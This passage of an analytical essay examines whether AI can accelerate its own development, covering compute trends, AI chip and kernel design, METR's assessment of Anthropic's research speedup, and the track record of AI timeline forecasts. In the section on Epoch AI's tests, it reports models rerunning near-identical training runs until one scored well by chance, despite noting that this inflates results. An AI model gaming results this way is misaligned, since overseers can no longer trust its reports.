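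They then based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes 80% of them would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening may indicate, the delays would be longer, growing from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50%.

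If the model is right, the earlier table understates the role of money, because all algorithmic progress would depend on growing compute, and spending accounts for 78% of that growth. With flat budgets, compute would grow at only 22% of its former rate on a log scale, and the horizon would double about every 32 months instead of every seven, which is slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

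The acceleration since 2024 doesn't fit this theory well. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a constant doubling time of seven months, but METR's revised data show a faster trend, while training compute kept growing at about the same rate. The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because companies found a new way to improve models, reinforcement learning, that at first needed only a small part of their compute. The essay predicted that the extra speed would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of the compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

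As with Wright's law, the historical record can't show what drives AI capabilities, because compute, research staff and time horizons have all grown exponentially. A clear change in the growth of compute would be a better test. Under OpenAI's plans, that change would come around 2028.

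## Can AI speed up the progress it depends on?

AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because its researchers use AI. It is much less certain that better AI can keep speeding up research by larger and larger amounts. That depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

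AI can help improve algorithms, chips and chip factories, but the benefits arrive at very different speeds. A better training method or a faster program can go into the next model within weeks or months. A new chip usually takes two or three years to get from first design to data centres. A factory takes about as long to build, and its manufacturing process takes even longer to develop. If AI doubled the speed of all chip design tomorrow, little of the benefit would reach model training before 2028.

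### Designing chips with AI

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to design chips with AI, and also the most disputed. It handles one step, floorplanning, in which engineers decide where on a chip to put large blocks such as memories. Poor placement makes the wires longer, so signals take more time and energy. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, reported that a neural network could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts, who needed months. The network places blocks one at a time and then receives a score based mainly on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. It is trained on earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

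Outside researchers could not reproduce the advantage. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). A commercial tool usually did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, reached a similar conclusion and criticised Google for withholding data needed to check its results.

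Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. Google also says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, and that in one of them the wires were about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts.

The reply weakens the failed replication as evidence against the original claim, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true. Google's best evidence comes from chip designs that nobody outside the company can examine. Its continued use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what the best commercial software would have produced.

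Other AI tools for chip design have been less controversial. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has a program called DSO.ai that searches thousands of settings for the rest of the design software, and customers have used it on hundreds of commercial chips. Nvidia trained a network to design small arithmetic circuits, some of which were 25% smaller than the standard software's versions at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 copies of such circuits. These savings are useful, but they apply to parts of a chip. Even if a tool made a whole chip 6% faster once per generation, that would add only 2 or 3% a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year. AI could matter more by letting companies design more kinds of chips or finish each one sooner.

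### Faster code

Software gives quicker results, partly because a computer can check them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. A second program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which frees up 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. It also found a 23% faster version of a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip and does part of the matrix multiplication in Gemini's training.

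That faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. AI would have to find many such improvements to speed up training substantially. But the search is easy to repeat, and Google DeepMind says this approach cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of expert work to days.

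Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

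The test shows how much better Claude has become at this kind of work, but real training runs can't speed up nearly as much. Unless Claude found a way to do fewer calculations, a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run already used 41%, so perfect code could have made it at most 2.4 times as fast.

A famous result from 2026 has even less practical effect on training. OpenAI's models found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 operations when n is very large, compared with about n³ for the ordinary method. The exponent describes how the work grows with n, but the total also depends on a constant multiplier. If the new method needs 1,000 × n^2.25 operations, it beats n³ only when n^0.75 is greater than 1,000, so the matrices must have more than 10,000 rows. With a constant of a million, they would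 need more than 100 million rows, and each matrix would fill more than 10 petabytes of memory even at one byte per entry.

Earlier record-setting methods for multiplying matrices had such large constant factors that nobody uses them in practice. Methods that save multiplications also tend to need more additions and more data movement, and they can let rounding errors build up. Tensor cores and systolic arrays are built for the ordinary method, so a new method would also have to overcome that hardware advantage. When a model generates text for only a few users, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so fewer multiplications would hardly help.

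### When would progress feed on itself?

A simple model separates feedback that grows from feedback that fades. It uses Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's formula for the growth of algorithmic efficiency A, with total research effort R in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

As before, λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 32% longer than the one before (2^0.4).

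Now suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If λ/β is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

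| | λ/β = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | λ/β = 1 (β = 0.6) | λ/β = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten (1,024-fold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the process. The model doesn't show how far efficiency could rise before then.

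Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and about 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 simulation, with a middle value of 1.2. We can get another rough figure from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work on time horizons, though they measure effort by computing power rather than by researchers. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year while experimental compute grows 5-fold, the ratio is about 0.8, and their interval for algorithmic progress gives a range of 0.4 to 2.2.

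None of these figures comes from a company where AI does all the research. The number of researchers and the amount of computing grew together in the historical data, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed.

Even with a ratio above 1, the feedback in the model requires AI to take over nearly all of the research, including the parts it does badly today. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of about 5. Yet chip progress never became self-accelerating, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them.

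### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to this model is that AI researchers need more than time to think. They have to test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting in a queue. One way to include this is to make research effort depend on labour L and experimental computing power C. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough version from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

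research effort = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). If AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency but the company gets no more chips, λ is effectively multiplied by 0.55. Progress then accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. In the table's first case, each doubling would take about 5% longer than the last, instead of less time.

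One reply from people who expect strong feedback is that companies keep buying chips. Kwa assumes that computing power triples every year, which alone would multiply research effort by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). This keeps progress going, but part of the growth would again come from spending on chips.

Another reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so C in effect rises along with A. If that held for every experiment, the threshold would go back to 1. But if the benefits of many improvements appear only in large training runs, as the Transformer's did, the most informative experiments will still need a lot of compute.

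AI researchers could also waste less computing by choosing experiments more carefully, catching bugs early and stopping unpromising runs. Nobody has good data on how much computing this would save.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on staff and computing at four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more researchers can keep making up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, the chips eventually hold progress back however many researchers there are. One version of the calculation gave 2.58, but another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave about zero. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and data from four companies are too little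 evidence to decide that.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

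Much of the case depends on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7-fold, and Zvi Mowshowitz explains that including the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute caused the change, so the main candidate is AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Isolating AI's contribution is much harder than measuring the index, because a faster pace could also come from hiring, a new training method or a model that happened to be unusually large.

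*Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic credited human research rather than AI's help for one of the largest jumps, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he suspected Mythos was about five times as large as its predecessor, since it cost about five times as much. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but thinks AI's share has grown since.

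Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect, but they deserve little weight. In February, Anthropic's researchers typically estimated that AI doubled their productivity. The median answer in a March poll of 130 employees was about 4-fold, and by October the average in informal polls had reached about 12-fold. In a 2025 METR experiment, however, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a true 4-fold gain very unlikely, and Greenblatt's estimate at the time was about 1.6-fold.

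Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as many lines a day to the company's code as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, because researchers shift their time towards whatever limits their output.

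The number 8 is the weak point, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and encourages people to build things they would not have bothered with before. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, a more cautious version of the model gives a gain of only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, and other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions.

Greenblatt's formula lets us compare these figures with METR's result. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in the rate of progress, AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With no extra computing, that speedup would require researchers to be 2.7 times as productive (1.72^(1/0.55)), which is close to Kwa's figure.

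However, the match is weaker than it looks, because part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not accelerate. Algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up by more than the total. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.44 = 1.72), which would require a 5-fold gain in productivity. A true gain between 2.7- and 5-fold would fit METR's result. The 12-fold gain from the October poll would not, unless most of the benefit went into work that doesn't raise benchmark scores.

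METR estimates that the true acceleration is between 1.3- and 3-fold. This range is wider than the statistical interval because the index could overstate or understate the acceleration. METR notes that the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects outside the tests.

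Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's roughly 100-page report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster too. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. That criticism makes it less likely that METR simply adopted the company's view, but readers still lack the redacted evidence.

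### No clear acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant.

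| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of internal index, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast, not significant |
| Start of the recent period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Share of new code written by AI | over 80% | over 75% |
| How people work with AI | mostly as an assistant | people still correct about 88% of code changes |
| Who judged the acceleration | METR, with access to internal data | the company, partly by questioning 12 senior staff |

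The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest. A 1.3-fold acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and Google DeepMind could easily have missed a real change of that size with about half a year of data. The similar shares of AI-written code are more puzzling. They suggest that this share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, since a company can have AI write most of its code and still have to wait for experiments and decisions.

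Google's leaders have described the situation differently. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get on the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the same month that Google was still "pretty far from the end state", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the lab's faster releases and better models, but he gave no measurements. Conditions may have changed in six weeks, but the October figures remain the better evidence.

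### Can AI invent a training method?

Coming up with a new method is different from making a known program faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI models can invent methods. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to come up with something as good as self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither had seen that method, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

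Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time lowered the figure to 15%. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, even though they wrote in their notes that this would inflate the results. A company using such agents would have to check everything they reported.

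Newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the method did better but did not match its performance. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after some failed experiments. Epoch AI has so far compared AI with only one human invention, and a published method is a demanding standard because researchers mostly publish their successes.

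*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a second experiment, which gave AI agents more freedom. Researchers gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

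The agents read the literature, set up machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they dropped their most ambitious plans within the first day on the basis of poor data, and never changed course. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They also spent less than half of the money. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. This could have lowered the scores, but probably not by enough to explain such clear rejections.

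AI companies report more encouraging examples. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). Anthropic had agents research whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

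Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to what the researcher had done 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. The improvement over five months is more informative than either figure alone, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

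AI agents do well when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly as an assistant. This weakness also limits how much more AI can speed up research as an assistant alone. If researchers used to spend a tenth of their time choosing directions and judging results, and AI made all their other work instantaneous, each could do at most ten times as much. By Greenblatt's formula, progress in algorithms would then be at most 3.5 times as fast with the same number of chips. Anthropic thinks that choosing directions makes up less than a tenth of the work. If the share were 5%, progress would be at most 5.2 times as fast.

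## How well do forecasts built on these trends perform?

Technologies that have been getting cheaper usually keep getting cheaper, but a ten-year cost forecast based on ten years of data can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are even less reliable, because they also depend on a guess about how much computing it needs. Engineers announced the end of Moore's law decades too early, and the date given by the best-known AI forecast of 2020 now looks about 20 years too late.

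### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this random walk, a bad year has a permanent effect because the next change starts from the new level. Forecasters more often draw a straight line through the data and treat a bad year as a temporary departure from it.

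To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent and K is known, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which add up over the years. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, so this term grows with the square of the horizon, but it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

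Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of this kind on 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They made each forecast from a past date, using only the previous five yearly changes, and compared 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years with what happened. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula for forecast errors implied. Shocks tended to be followed by others in the same direction, and when the researchers allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

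The test makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Experts don't necessarily do better, though. For several decades, their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

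We can apply the method to AI chips, whose performance per dollar rose about 47% a year between 2016 and 2025. Suppose we have a ten-year record of growth at that rate and forecast ten years ahead. AI chips have too few years of data to measure K, but it was between 0.24 and 0.38 for transistors, memory chips and disk drives, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess. With independent shocks, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.3 × √(10 + 10²/10), or 1.34 on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond's correction for related shocks raises it to 1.78. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so it runs from the central forecast divided by 9.8 to the central forecast multiplied by 9.8.

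| Years ahead | Gain if the trend continues | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.2-fold | 1.1- to 4.4-fold |
| 5 | 6.9-fold | 1.7- to 27-fold |
| 10 | 47-fold | 5- to 460-fold |

An error of 9.8-fold equals about six years of growth at the trend rate. Thirty years of data would narrow the ten-year forecast range only to between 7- and 310-fold. The direction of change is much more certain than the amount, since the chance of no improvement in ten years is under 2%.

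### Dating AI by the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to match the human brain, then used their hardware curves to predict when $1,000 would buy one. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which seems to make about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

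Moravec expected that in the 2020s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as he estimated the brain has. The 2023 graphics card that fell far short of Kurzweil's forecast provided about 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000 in 2001 money, so Moravec's hardware forecast came true, at least for programs that can run in parallel. At 47% growth a year, the 200-fold gap between the two brain estimates takes about 14 years to close, whereas Kurzweil had argued that even a large error in the estimate would move the date by only a few years.

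Moravec's estimate had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting the brain at 10^12 operations per second in 1974 and thinking that an Apollo-scale effort could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure tenfold and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. He raised it tenfold again in the 1990s, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

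Moravec's method left out the computation needed for learning. A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to do the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that trained GPT-4. Moravec foresaw that companies would train programs on large central machines, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy the results. A machine that powerful would still have needed more than six years to train GPT-4.

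Moravec also expected that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run because they can sell the trained model to millions of users. In a commentary on Moravec's article, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, he noted, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since done something similar, though without firing the other researchers.

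Neither man thought fast hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient", and Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected computers of the required speed to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050. But no one can estimate from the hardware curves how long the software will take to develop.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Cotra's report kept the comparison with biology but applied it to the compute needed for training. Some of its reference points, or anchors, started from the brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected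 when higher spending and better chips and algorithms would supply enough effective compute, with a central estimate in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumed rates with Epoch AI's later measurements. The assumed rate for training compute below comes from dividing the other two.

| Growth per year | Assumed in 2020 | Measured later |
| --- | --- | --- |
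| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a log scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, which found 1.7-fold progress a year, and lowered the rate because narrow benchmarks might exaggerate progress towards general ability. She said at the time that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The measured rate is also uncertain, and may hold only while training runs keep growing.

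Errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the estimate of required compute. Closing a gap of 12 powers of ten takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only 12 years at 10.7-fold. Misjudging the required compute by a factor of ten moves the forecast date by less than two years at either rate.

Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model added the effect of AI speeding up research and gave a date in the early 2040s. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 recalculation, moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Correcting the growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. Assuming that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks reduced the effective compute still needed by a factor of several thousand, and by itself moved the date to 2032. The 2.5% figure is a judgement with little data behind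 it.

Critics doubted that any amount of compute could serve as a proxy for an ability. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* pointed out that nobody could specify a set of designs small enough to search and sure to contain one that would scale to human-level AI, so having as much compute as evolution used would not guarantee success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, also rejected the biological anchors and expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant.

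Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms but defends the report as a way to set limits on the date. Lin's objection also applies to that use, because even the evolutionary anchor is a limit only if researchers can find a suitable design.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the past six years favour Cotra on this point, since AI has advanced largely through more compute and steadily better methods. This supports using effective compute to track progress, but it doesn't confirm any particular threshold. Cotra's report was overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attributed this to using single fixed values for uncertain rates, the same problem that the τ²/m term measures for cost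 trends.

### Announcing the end too early

People who predicted the end of Moore's law usually identified real obstacles but underestimated how many ways there were around them.

| Prediction | Reason | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1970s: the end is near | details of 3 micrometres, close to the wavelength of the light that printed them; heat; radiation that corrupted memory | decades of further doubling |
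| 1996: perhaps a decade left | details near 0.1 micrometres; leakage; heat; factories costing $1 billion | clock speeds stalled around 2005, but density kept rising |
| 2001: over by 2019 (Kurzweil) | transistor features only a few atoms wide | density still rising, but much more slowly |
| 2016: no more shrinking after 2021 (the industry's roadmap) | smaller transistors would no longer pay | density kept rising; cost per transistor probably rose from N2 onwards |

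Moravec, who describes the first two waves of warnings, explains that solutions to the problems of the 1970s, including shorter-wavelength light, better insulators and lower voltages, had existed in laboratories for years, but engineers working on existing processes had barely noticed them. Once the problems became urgent, companies paid to turn the solutions into products.

The 1996 warnings were more accurate than their reputation suggests. They were too pessimistic about density but roughly right about speed, because Dennard scaling ended. Moravec was too optimistic. He expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing existing ones within about a decade, which did not happen.

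### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its model's main input twice this year. The model first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

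By August the group had found what it called huge weaknesses in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For example, going from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

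The November forecast depends mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of their scenario. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they all now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

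A single estimate from one company therefore moved the forecast by more than a year. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's range implies an uplift from AI of between 1.24- and 2.6-fold. The gain above 1 is almost seven times as large at the high end as at the low end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If that gain doubled every six months, this range alone would make the date uncertain by about 16 months. The forecast would also fail if a shortage of computing for experiments stopped uplift from growing exponentially, or if AI stayed poor at deciding what to research.

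In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the risk of such rapid change in 2027 seriously but thinks forecasters have reacted too strongly to METR's report. He also warns that one missed date doesn't prove a forecaster was wrong to worry, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see half of events happen after their median dates.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, appeared on the same day as the November forecast and offers a different outlook. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their outlook therefore rests mainly on a pace of change that has no agreed measure and no trend to extrapolate. They also see a "growing chasm" between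 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest where AI can have large effects without many organisations changing. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, and attackers can use AI against organisations that haven't adopted it. The two forecasts are partly compatible, since one company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts took many years to adapt. A speedup at Anthropic that levels off next year would be evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. Rapid progress on open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations, would count against the forecast by Kapoor and colleagues.
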